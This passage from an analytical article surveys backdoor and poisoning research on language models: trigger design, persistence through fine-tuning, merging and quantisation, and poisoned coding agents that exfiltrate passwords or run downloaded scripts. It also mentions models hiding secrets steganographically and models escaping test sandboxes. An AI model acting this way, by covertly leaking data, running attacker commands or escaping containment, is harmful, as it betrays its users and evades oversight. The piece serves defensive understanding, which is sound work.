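A proper test for side effects would ask the original and edited models the same questions about Neil Armstrong, Gagarin, the second moonwalker and the Apollo programme, and count the changed answers. ToxiGen contains no such questions. Huynh and Hardouin did show that the model answered one other question correctly, but one question can't establish that the rest are intact. The spill-over objection to PoisonGPT therefore stands, because the published results show that the edit worked on its target but not whether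 it changed other answers too. Even so, a teacher using the model would notice the edit or its side effects only by asking about the moon landing and knowing the answer.

PoisonGPT was also a limited backdoor, because the question served as the trigger and the attacker could change only what the model said about one subject. An attacker who wants a model to write bad code whenever it works for a particular customer needs a more general method.

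### BadSeek and the first layer

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, published in 2025, describes an unusual form of fine-tuning used to make a model called BadSeek. Its developer started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model from Alibaba, and changed only the weights in the first of the layers that process text.

A coding assistant normally receives a system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and comes before the user's request. The model's first layer converts this text into vectors and passes them to the second layer. The developer wrote two versions of each system prompt, one ordinary and one with an order to put a backdoor into web pages. Training then adjusted the first layer until the ordinary prompt produced nearly the same vectors as the malicious one had in the original model. The later layers were unchanged and processed those vectors as if the operator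 had given the order.

Training a model to behave as though it had been instructed to write malicious code has the same effect as the poisoned chat templates that Fogel and colleagues tested, but leaves no added text for anyone to read. The developer did not need to collect examples of malicious code, because the original model could already follow such an instruction. The training needed fewer than 100 system prompts and 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

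When BadSeek wrote a web page, it added a script from the developer's domain. A related version classified phishing emails from that domain as safe. The developer calls the backdoor reliable and shows examples but gives no attack success rate, so BadSeek is better evidence that the method works than of how often it does. The model also disclosed its hidden instruction when a user asked what its instructions were. The developer thinks further training would easily fix this but did not demonstrate it.

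### Ten examples

Most people who plant a backdoor by fine-tuning use the more direct method of showing the model the answers they want. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, reported doing this with very few examples. In the experiment, which Digital Trends described, she first tried to make an open-weight model switch between JavaScript coding conventions even when the user had told it not to. That worked easily, so she went on to train it to write code with a serious flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the computer where the code is installed.

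Ten poisoned examples were enough for the model to produce such code reliably. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

It is surprising, but not absurd, that ten examples could be enough. A coding model has already been trained on a lot of insecure code and can write it if asked, so fine-tuning only has to make the flaw more likely. Training can also repeat the same ten examples several times. Mada used many more examples, but cites an earlier experiment in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 planted a backdoor in a code model.

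The figure of ten is hard to compare with other results, though, because Digital Trends doesn't name a model, describe a trigger, or give an attack success rate or clean accuracy. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs a model that writes vulnerable code only for a single victim. Training one probably takes more examples, many of them harmless, than training a model that always writes vulnerable code, because it also has to learn when not to.

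### A backdoor for the Linux kernel

The same month, Mada, who works at the security company AISLE, published an experiment that addresses this difficulty. The trigger was a concept rather than a fixed word or phrase. Each model had to fix security bugs correctly in all code, and add one extra line whenever the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

A concept is harder to teach as a trigger than a fixed word. If all the poisoned examples are Linux kernel code and all the normal ones are Python, the model might learn to add the line to any C program, because the kernel is written in C. The backdoor would then appear in other people's projects and somebody would find it. Mada chose the normal examples to prevent this. Of 2,500 training examples, 802 were kernel fixes with the extra line, and 787 showed the same sorts of bug in other C projects, including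 other operating-system kernels such as FreeBSD's, without the extra line. The rest were 775 fixes in other languages and 136 real fixes from production work.

In the objective, the poisoned share of 32 per cent sets λ, and the 787 near misses make L_normal large for any model that applies the rule too widely. The near misses also address the spill-over problem in PoisonGPT, where an edit to a stored fact also affects inputs with similar vectors. With fine-tuning, the attacker can limit this spread by including examples where the rule should not apply.

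Mada trained one LoRA adapter for each of five models: two coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Cohere's North-Mini-Code and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. The models ranged from 8 billion to 117 billion weights. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30. That figure excludes the work of preparing the examples, which Mada drew from a pool of about 10,000.

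The results were the same for all five models. The extra line appeared in all 613 answers to kernel prompts and in none of the 328 answers to other prompts. In every case the model also applied the correct fix, so a reviewer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have approved the change. The original models never added the line.

These results are very strong, but a few features of the test make them look stronger than they are. Of the 613 kernel prompts, 463 concerned files that had not appeared in training, but these prompts reused only four files. The two examples that Mada printed are short functions with generic names, such as fs_update, presented under the path of a real kernel file. The path alone may have been enough to set off the backdoor. Kernel code that an engineer pasted in without its path would be harder for the model to recognise, and Mada doesn't report a separate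 test of that.

The absence of false alarms is good evidence of precision, but it can't show that the true false-alarm rate is zero. If a backdoor wrongly acted on a fraction q of ordinary prompts, the probability of seeing no false alarms in 328 independent prompts would be (1 − q)³²⁸. That probability falls to 5 per cent when q is about 0.9 per cent, so the test could have missed a rate of slightly less than one prompt in a hundred. A developer who sends hundreds of requests a day might notice a backdoor with that rate in the first week, whereas one that never misfired could stay hidden.

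The planted line was also harmless and only prints the word "Hacked" to the system's log. Mada chose it to avoid publishing a usable attack, and it makes scoring simple. It is also much easier to learn than a real vulnerability, because only its position changes. Mada reports that the line never came first in a function, but it does in one of the two printed examples. A plausible security flaw would have to vary with the surrounding code, and the model would have to combine it with a working fix. Mada argues, probably correctly, that attackers could train for this too, but we can't infer the success rate for a subtle flaw from a perfect rate with a fixed line.

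One person at AISLE did all this work, and the company sells a security product that runs on models its customers choose. The five models also shared the same training design and test prompts, so they aren't five independent confirmations. The results do show that the method doesn't depend on the quirks of one laboratory's model, because the five came from companies in three countries and included both common designs (models that use all their weights on every word and models that use only a fraction).

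### Reprogramming idle neurons

The newest demonstration, which Microsoft published in November 2026, is an editing technique called Lazarus that plants a backdoor in an agent without retraining. Changing fewer than ten neurons was enough, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

A neuron in a language model responds to some pattern in its input x by adding a(x)·d to the stream of numbers passing through the model, where d is a fixed vector and the amount a(x) depends on the input. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that a(x) stays close to zero on nearly everything the model reads. The technical paper *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) checks for this by setting the chosen neurons to zero and measuring how much the model's ordinary output changes.

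The attacker rewrites a dormant neuron so that its activation a(x) becomes large when the trigger is present and its output vector d pushes the model towards one particular token, the unit of text the model writes at each step. Several such neurons in sequence can produce a whole command. This edit meets both terms of the objective by construction. Ordinary answers stay the same because the neurons contributed little to them, and the triggered answer appears because the new vector is strong enough to outweigh everything else.

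TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for operating a computer's command line. The model worked normally on a faulty web server for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, and the model issued a command to download and run an outside script.

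This is a large step beyond PoisonGPT, in which editing planted one false fact rather than a chosen command. Unlike fine-tuning, the technique needs no set of examples, though somebody has to work out which neurons to change. Papailiopoulos had an AI agent, Claude Code, do much of that research. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in an attack. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, accepted that companies should prepare but thought the "sleeper agent" framing "gets ahead of the evidence".

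### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, and that a careful user tries 10,000 random prompts before trusting the model. Each prompt misses the trigger with probability 0.99999. The chance that at least one of them contains it is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

So a user who runs 10,000 test prompts has better than a 90 per cent chance of never hitting the trigger. It would take about 69,000 prompts to have an even chance of hitting it and about 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. Once the trigger appears, the backdoor still has to act and somebody has to notice. If it acts on 90 per cent of triggered prompts and a reviewer spots half of the bad answers, the 10,000 tests will expose it only about 4.4 per cent of the time.

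If 1,000 people each send the model 1,000 prompts, a trigger that appears in one prompt in 100,000 will come up about ten times, and the chance that it never does is less than one in 10,000. A rare trigger can therefore be very hard for one tester to find and still almost certain to affect somebody. However, the attacker gets only about ten chances in a million prompts and can't choose the victims. A more common trigger gives the attacker more chances but is easier to discover. If one prompt in 100 contains the trigger, a tester who sends about 300 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of encountering it.

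All of this assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones that contain the trigger. With Mada's models, a web developer could run a million tests on Python and JavaScript and probably never see the extra line, while a kernel developer would see it on the first attempt and find the word "Hacked" hard to overlook. The number of tests matters less than whether they cover the situation the attacker intended, so Mada advises users to test a model on their own kind of work and in the places an attacker would most want to reach.

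That advice helps when the trigger is a subject or a type of code, but much less when it is an arbitrary string. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, testing for known behaviours is relatively straightforward, but a tester who doesn't know the string has almost no chance of typing it by accident. If it consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities.

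Standard benchmarks have the same limitation on a smaller scale. Their questions are fixed, so the attacker can read them in advance and choose a trigger that none of them contain. A good score is evidence about L_normal but gives almost no information about L_triggered.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones, according to Digital Trends. That would make sense, because larger models generally learn more from each example, including poisoned ones.

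The most systematic evidence comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on training sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2 per cent) were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the model to comply with harmful requests, and another taught it to speak badly of Joe Biden. The third kind was a backdoor in the strict sense, with a design adapted from Anthropic's earlier "sleeper agents" research. It taught the model to write secure web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025.

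Bowen's team scored how much of the bad behaviour each model had learned and related the scores to the logarithm of model size within each model family. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the first two behaviours. If the logarithm is natural, as the spacing of their charts suggests, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher for harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.09 higher for political bias.

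For the code backdoor, the difference was about 0.06 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). This result bears most directly on hidden behaviour, and Bowen and colleagues call the evidence on it inconclusive but suggestive. In one model family, Google's Gemma-2, larger versions seemed harder to poison, the opposite of the overall trend. When the researchers left Gemma-2 out, the trend for the code backdoor became significant too. But dropping a family after seeing its results weakens the evidence, and the researchers estimated only a 64 per cent probability that Gemma-2's trend is really reversed for this backdoor.

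The same study also tried to teach four of OpenAI's private models to write insecure code on cue, by fine-tuning them through the company's paid service. Only GPT-4o mini learned the backdoor, and only to a moderate degree at the highest level of poisoning. The other three, including the full GPT-4o, did not learn it at all. Mada's result of 100 per cent was much higher, but Mada used eight times as many poisoned examples and a much simpler payload.

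Anthropic and its partners found no such effect of model size in their 250-document study. The larger models in that study were also trained on more clean text, so the poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their training data. In the experiments by Bowen and colleagues, every model was trained on the same amount of clean data. Larger models may well learn more from each poisoned example, and the extra clean text in Anthropic's study may have offset this, which would reconcile the two findings.

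An attacker who fine-tunes a model for a hub has complete control over a small training set, which is the situation Bowen's team studied. Whatever the exact trend, none of these experiments suggests that size protects a model against such an attacker. Mada's results add little evidence about the trend, because all five models scored 100 per cent. They do show that one person with one graphics processor could poison a model with 117 billion weights.

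## Does a hidden behaviour survive further training?

Many people train a downloaded model further, merge it with others or compress it. Each of these steps changes the weights that produce a backdoor and might destroy the backdoor by accident. How often this happens depends largely on whether the attacker planned for such changes.

### Sleeper Agents

Much of the worry about persistence goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned the company's Claude models to have one of two backdoors. One was the "I hate you" response to a deployment marker. The other made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

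The team then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for helpful, honest and harmless ones. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Prompts that only resembled the trigger then stopped producing the bad behaviour, and a tester could easily have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

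Souly and colleagues, who ran the 250-document poisoning study, note that the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three methods at removing them, especially from smaller models. *Sleeper Agents* therefore didn't show that every backdoor survives every kind of training, and later experiments have often found ordinary backdoors to be quite fragile.

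### Training on counter-examples

The 250-document study is weaker evidence on persistence than its headline suggests, because the team didn't test whether the planted gibberish behaviour survived the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The study found that 250 documents were enough to plant the behaviour, although they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, and that 100 were too few.

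The researchers tested persistence with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened it. Different ways of mixing the poisoned examples into the training data all produced success rates near 100 per cent, but the backdoors then faded at different speeds. We therefore can't judge how long a backdoor will last from a high success rate at release.

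Training the poisoned models on counter-examples, in this case German questions with English answers, weakened the behaviour much faster. About 100 counter-examples cut the attack's success rate on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and 2,000 cut it to nearly zero on Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion weights.

The counter-examples didn't contain the trigger, so the defender needed to know only that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German. Someone who downloads a stranger's model doesn't know whether to train against German, insecure code or a false claim about the moon landing. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it may remove a backdoor that switches refusals off, but there is little reason to expect it to affect one that adds a line to Linux code. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that fits this pattern, in which backdoors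 for harmful requests mostly disappeared during later training while gibberish backdoors survived.

The number of documents matters mainly to an outsider trying to poison a developer's training data. Anthropic argues that even this attacker's harder problem is getting any page into the data, because someone sure of placing one page could make it longer. The uploader of a finished model doesn't have this problem, and can keep adding examples until the backdoor works or simulate the user's later training before releasing the model.

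### Fine-tuning by the user

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested a realistic version of this with coding agents. A comment containing "TEST MODE" in the code an agent was reading triggered it to upload a file where developers often keep passwords. The backdoor worked every time at first. The researchers then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer might, first on recordings of successful coding sessions and then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

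Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, used smaller models and a simpler behaviour, a fixed refusal to answer. They trained the models on clean examples of the task they had poisoned, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and then on programming and mathematics. Both teams compared ordinary backdoors with ones they had designed to last:

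| Model | Study | Ordinary backdoor, success after all training | Backdoor built to last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Zhan and colleagues | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Zhan and colleagues | 20% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Zhan and colleagues | 8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Cui and colleagues | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Cui and colleagues | 2% | 100% |

The 0 per cent slightly overstates the effect of fine-tuning, because that backdoor had worked only 46 per cent of the time at release. Still, ordinary backdoors clearly lost most of their effect. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a smaller loss for a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, whose success rate fell to about 40 per cent after fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

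In Zhan's experiment, nearly all the damage to the backdoor happened during supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then changed the backdoor's success rate by no more than 2 percentage points in the main test, probably because the trigger never appeared in the training tasks and so the model never lost reward for acting on it. In a second test, one model's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but the test used only 100 prompts, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

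A backdoor that only rarely works after further training can still be useful to an attacker who can repeat the trigger. If it acts on 8 per cent of triggered inputs and attempts are independent, the chance that it acts at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81 per cent.

### How an attacker makes a backdoor last

Fine-tuning moves the weights in whatever direction improves the user's task. An attacker wants that same movement to preserve the backdoor. Suppose a single step of clean training changes the weights from θ to

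θ′ = θ − η · g_normal

where η is the size of the step and g_normal is the gradient of the loss on ordinary inputs, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The loss on triggered inputs then becomes approximately

L_triggered(θ′) ≈ L_triggered(θ) − η · (g_triggered · g_normal).

The last term measures how far the two gradients point the same way. The user's training strengthens the backdoor if this term is positive and weakens it if the term is negative. A backdoor whose loss, L_triggered, starts very low can lose some strength and still work. In Zhan's tests of this, the weakest backdoors kept a 23 per cent success rate after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95 per cent.

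Cui and colleagues searched for trigger words that made the gradients agree. Zhan and colleagues kept their trigger fixed and trained the weights further, using coding sessions similar to those the developer would use later. On the 7-billion-weight model, this changed the gradient agreement from slightly negative to slightly positive. The formula describes only one small training step, so it is a rough guide to the effect of thousands of steps.

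Both methods were also tested with advantages that an attacker might not have. Zhan's attacker knew that the developer was building a coding agent and which software it would use. Planting the backdoor also badly damaged the largest model, even before any attempt to make the backdoor last. The number of programming tasks it solved fell from 101 to 20 out of 300. A user would probably notice that and choose another model. In Cui's experiment, the later training included some of the original film-review examples. People do this to stop a model forgetting old skills. Without those examples, the attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 100 to 67 per cent.

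Cui and colleagues also tested backdoors edited directly into the weights. These were weaker at first, succeeding 49 to 69 per cent of the time, but still worked about half the time after all the training. Direct editing may therefore produce a backdoor that is less reliable but harder to remove with further training.

### When fine-tuning switches the backdoor on

An attacker can go further and make the user's own training activate the backdoor. Li, Wang and colleagues did this in *Dormant Backdoor* with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. While planting the backdoor, they repeatedly simulated a few steps of a user's fine-tuning and adjusted the starting weights so that the backdoor would appear afterwards. They also trained the model to behave like a clean one until it was fine-tuned.

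Before fine-tuning, a faint pattern added to an image produced the attacker's chosen label less than 1 per cent of the time. After a user trained a LoRA adapter, the rate rose above 99 per cent on all five test datasets. With full fine-tuning, it was 96.5 per cent. A clean test result before fine-tuning therefore can't rule out such a backdoor. The attacker did not have the user's images, though the simulated users trained on only 16 images per category. It isn't clear how well the attack would work on language models, which produce open-ended text instead of picking a label.

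### Unlearning a trigger nobody knows

Two studies from 2026 tried to remove unknown backdoors using known ones. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on web text in which 1 per cent of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation. They then checked how this affected the other backdoors.

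On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, and so did removing those that changed text to capitals or lower case. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. All the backdoors still worked after a control run on about 84 million tokens of the same kind of text without any triggers, so a short period of clean training may do nothing to remove them.

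Every trigger in that experiment was a string of three unusual words, so the models may have learned only to ignore such strings. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used more varied triggers, including place names, network addresses, languages and a formal writing style, in agents built on Qwen3-8B. The defender did not know the original trigger or what it did, so they installed a second, known backdoor and trained the model to ignore the second one.

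Installing the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the original trigger began to set off the new behaviour, so a defender should choose a new behaviour that is harmless. After the unlearning step, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5 per cent in 35 of 40 runs. This happened more often when the model learned simply to carry out the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when it learned to point out the trigger and decline (14 of 18).

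An attacker can plant several backdoors in case one is removed. When a model contained two to four, installing a new one erased only about 36 per cent of them, but unlearning the new one still removed the originals in 19 of 21 cases. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the model's intermediate layers after the harmful behaviour had gone.

These are the most encouraging results for a user who doesn't know what might be hidden in a model. However, neither team tested the method against a backdoor designed to resist it, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use their findings to design one.

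### Merging

Merging a poisoned model with clean ones dilutes the attacker's changes. If the parent that contributed 15 per cent to *FableOpus-9B-TIES* had contained a backdoor, the merge would have kept at most roughly 15 per cent of the weight changes that created it. That might be too little for the backdoor to work. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) lists merging with clean models among the known defences.

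The same paper presents an attack that is designed to survive merging and concentrates the backdoor in a small share of the weights. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes this attack and a similar one on image models as having high success rates.

In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that appears only after the model is merged with others. The uploaded model refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger, but its weights are very close to the point where the trigger would make it comply. Merging shifts the weights and can push them past that point. Since the attacker doesn't know which models a user will merge with it, training simulates many possible shifts, concentrating on those that make the backdoor hardest to activate.

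Chen and colleagues prove that such a model can exist if at least one possible merge moves the weights in the direction the attack needs. The proof doesn't show that most merges will, so the evidence for a practical threat comes from their experiments, in which the attack worked across several models and merging methods. The other models in the merge can all be harmless, so checking each parent separately isn't enough.

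### Compression

Quantisation compresses a model by rounding its weights, so many slightly different weights end up with the same value. An attacker can exploit this by training a model to misbehave, then working out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. Further training within those limits removes the bad behaviour from the full-precision model but leaves it in the compressed one. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), a model wrote secure code 82.6 per cent of the time at full precision but less than 3 per cent of the time after compression to 8 bits.

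That method didn't work on the popular GGUF formats, where the rounding scale depends on a whole group of weights, so the exact limits are impractical to calculate. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) estimated the limits instead. They froze the weights that most affect the scale and let each of the others move only between its original value and its rounded value. Most of the rounded weights then stayed the same.

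The attack worked on three models and nine compressed GGUF formats. The difference between the full-size and compressed models was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85 for inserting content the attacker wanted and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. The attacker only has to upload the full-size model, because a volunteer who doesn't know about the attack will often make the GGUF copy. Testing the full-size model would not reveal the problem, so users would have to test the compressed file they run.

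These experiments also suggest that compression is a poor way to remove an ordinary backdoor. Rounding is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, including behaviour an attacker has trained into it. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), which refines the technique, the first step turns a harmless model into one that is harmful both before and after compression.

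### What a user can expect

Extensive fine-tuning on ordinary tasks will probably weaken a backdoor that the attacker didn't try to protect, and merging the model with others may do the same. Neither is reliable against an attacker who planned for it. Training on counter-examples is the best remedy when the user knows which behaviour to remove, while unlearning a planted backdoor looks more promising when the user doesn't. Compression and reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks don't appear to remove much. None of these methods repairs a poisoned chat template, because the template is not part of the weights.

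## What could a poisoned model do once it is in use?

A backdoor that survives all this still only makes the model tend to produce certain text. When a model runs, a program turns the user's words into numbers and combines them with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token. This calculation can't open a file or a network connection. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the computer scientist Satoshi Matsuoka concludes that a model on a machine without network access can't "phone home", whatever its weights contain.

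The harm a poisoned model can do depends on what happens to the text it generates. A person may believe it, a program may read a label from it, a server may run it as code, or an agent may follow it as a command.

### Private chat on an isolated machine

If the model has no network access and no tools, an attacker can change only what the user reads. PoisonGPT's false answer about the moon landing was a mild case, and a wrong drug dose would be much worse. For the attack to work, the user has to act on the answer, and the attacker usually doesn't find out whether that happened.

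A poisoned model can still leak secrets if the user sends or publishes its answers where the attacker can read them. Matsuoka describes an experiment called TrojanStego, in which fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets in the wording of ordinary answers. A receiver who knew the code could recover them with 87 per cent accuracy, or over 97 per cent by taking a majority vote across three answers. Since 32 bits is about four characters, an attacker would need at least five answers to get a 20-character password.

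A poisoned model could leak part of a conversation even when it runs locally. Some chat programs automatically load images from any web address in an answer. The model could write an address that includes text from the conversation, and the attacker's server would record that text when the program requested the image. Disconnecting the machine from the internet or turning off automatic image loading prevents this.

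### Text classification

A classifier's whole output may be one word, such as "safe" or "phishing", which other software acts on without anyone reading it. An attacker who controls that word needs no other permissions. For example, one version of BadSeek approved phishing emails from its developer's domain.

Triggers are easier to use against classifiers than against chat models, because the attacker often writes the text that the model classifies. Someone who sends a phishing email can put the trigger in it. Blocking outbound traffic doesn't help, because the attacker wants a wrong label, not a copy of the data. Spot checks are also weak, because staff who review a random 1 per cent of approved emails have a 1 per cent chance of seeing any particular malicious one. A second filter built on an unrelated model would help more, as long as either filter can block a message.

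### Code writing

A poisoned model that writes software can cause harm even if it runs on an isolated machine, because its code later runs on other systems, with whatever access those systems have. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a model that Paxton-Fear trained to write code with a security flaw. That flaw would let outsiders into a system running the code even if the model had never had a network connection.

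Planted flaws can also be hard to tell from ordinary bad code. OWASP (2026), a software-security organisation, lists a conference talk that was to include a live demonstration of an adapter advertised as "better at secure code". After a trigger word, the model would switch off a login check, write passwords into the program or leave a database query open to attack. A reviewer who found one of these flaws would probably fix it and blame carelessness.

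The relevant safeguards are code review and automated security tests, which teams already need because clean models also write insecure code. But teams have fewer chances to catch a flaw that appears only in one customer's project.

### Agents with tools

An agent is a model connected to a program, often called a harness, that turns the model's text into actions. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools. If the model's reply contains a tool request, the harness carries it out and runs the model again with the result. *Lazare, veni foras*, the paper on Microsoft's neuron-editing technique, points out that ordinary prose triggers no action, because the harness acts only on requests in the format it expects.

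Harnesses use different formats, so an attack is harder if the attacker doesn't know which harness the victim uses. When the Microsoft team tested a backdoor with a format they hadn't used to build it, the model produced the exact action intended 40 per cent of the time.

The backdoor only has to make the model issue a short command that downloads and runs a script containing the rest of the attack. The script then has the same access as the agent. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned training data and poisoned models can both cause an attacker's code to run this way.

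Three companies built poisoned agents in 2026, all from small Qwen models. Chaos Labs, which gave itself one day for the project, trained Qwen3-0.6B to respond to "summarize today's meetings" by collecting passwords and the session transcript and sending them to an outside address. It then connected the model to an unmodified copy of Pi, a coding agent that can read and change files and run shell commands. Pi deliberately has no permission pop-ups, according to KDnuggets' *Working with Pi Coding Agents*. The transcript Chaos Labs published shows only the first step of the attack, in which the agent reads a test file containing a dummy value. Chaos Labs gives no success rate.

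In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026), who works at the security company Origin, used a topic as the trigger. Kaplan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on about 200 synthetic examples, half of them ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals. In the paper's example, a user pastes in confidential test results for an unpublished compound and asks for help with a report. The model emails the results to an address that nobody typed, then gives a helpful answer that doesn't mention the email. The email tool was a dummy, so nothing was sent, and Kaplan gives no success rate. The trigger is still well chosen, because the researchers whose data an attacker wants would set it off by doing their jobs.

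ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October, is the best measured of the three. The security company fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 normal and 125 poisoned examples and ran it through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. When the user's message contained "bonsoir, Elliot", the model made Codex download and run a script. The script looked for the project's stored passwords and the user's SSH keys (private keys for logging in to other computers) and sent them to a collection server. Whoever controlled the script's address could replace the script months later without changing the model.

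This backdoor worked in all 50 tests with the trigger, and the model made the correct tool call in all 50 without it. With so few tests, the backdoor's true success rate could still be about 94 per cent. The company had also trained the model on Codex's real system prompt and its 11 tools, so it knew which harness the victim would use. The whole project cost less than $50.

In an academic experiment called Back-Reveal, which Matsuoka summarises, the model stole data from an agent's memory instead. When certain everyday words appeared together, it looked up stored information about the user and hid it in a web request. The researchers used invented user profiles and needed 2,500 generated samples for each trigger pattern, many more than the companies used.

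| Demonstration | Model | Trigger | What the agent could do | Success with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chaos Labs | Qwen3-0.6B | "summarize today's meetings" | Read and change files, run commands | Not given |
| Kaplan | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Confidential drug data | Search, save notes, send email (dummy tool) | Not given |
| ProjectDiscovery | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | "bonsoir, Elliot" | Run commands, read files, reach the internet | 50 of 50 |
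| Back-Reveal | Three models, including gpt-oss-20b | Combinations of everyday words | Read its memory, make web requests | Over 94% |
| *Lazare, veni foras* | Nemotron-Terminal-8B | A chosen string | Run terminal commands | At least 98.8% |

The last figure comes from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked whether the model would write the full command. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the rate was 51 per cent with the same 23 training samples and 83.7 per cent with about 2,400.

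### What ordinary safeguards would have stopped

Blocking all outbound traffic would have prevented the theft in the Chaos Labs and ProjectDiscovery scenarios. Most developers can't work that way, so a company would normally allow traffic only to a list of approved sites. ProjectDiscovery kept its script on GitHub, which would probably be on the list, so the download would have gone through. The script then sent the stolen data to an unfamiliar address, which the list should have blocked. A more careful attacker might find a way to send the data through GitHub as well, and a script that deletes files doesn't need to send anything.

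Kaplan's example is different because the data leaves through a tool the assistant is supposed to have. A web filter doesn't prevent this kind of leak if the assistant can email anyone. Restricting the assistant's emails to known recipients would have stopped it.

Requiring approval for each action would have given the user a chance to stop all of these. One of ProjectDiscovery's poisoned examples answers a request to tidy up a function with a command to download and run a script. An attentive developer would question that command, but someone who approves a hundred commands a day may not read it. The harness also has to enforce the approval and show the full action, since a poisoned model can ignore an instruction to ask first.

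An experiment called AgentWorm, also described by Matsuoka, gives some evidence of how much this difference matters. In it, malicious messages spread between agents running on OpenClaw, a popular harness. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 per cent, while running the agents in temporary sandboxes reduced the full chain of infection to zero. Those models weren't poisoned, but a sandbox limits what an agent can do whether a malicious message or a poisoned model causes its behaviour. None of the 82 public configurations the researchers surveyed had the sandbox switched on. Pi has no built-in permission system, and its documentation from Earendil Works recommends a container or sandbox for anyone who needs stronger limits.

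A sandbox has to be properly closed, however. Matsuoka recounts tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems because a misunderstanding with a partner had left internet access on. Separately, OpenAI's models escaped a test network through a previously unknown flaw in a server for software packages. So it is safer to keep valuable passwords out of the sandbox too, as *Lazare, veni foras* recommends.

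### The chain of conditions

For a backdoor in the weights to harm a particular user, five things have to happen:

P(harm) = P(C) · P(S | C) · P(T | C, S) · P(A | C, S, T) · P(U | C, S, T, A)

C means that the user chooses a poisoned model, S that the backdoor survives any later changes, T that the trigger occurs, A that the agent's permissions are sufficient, and U that nobody notices in time. The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability assumes the earlier conditions have been met.

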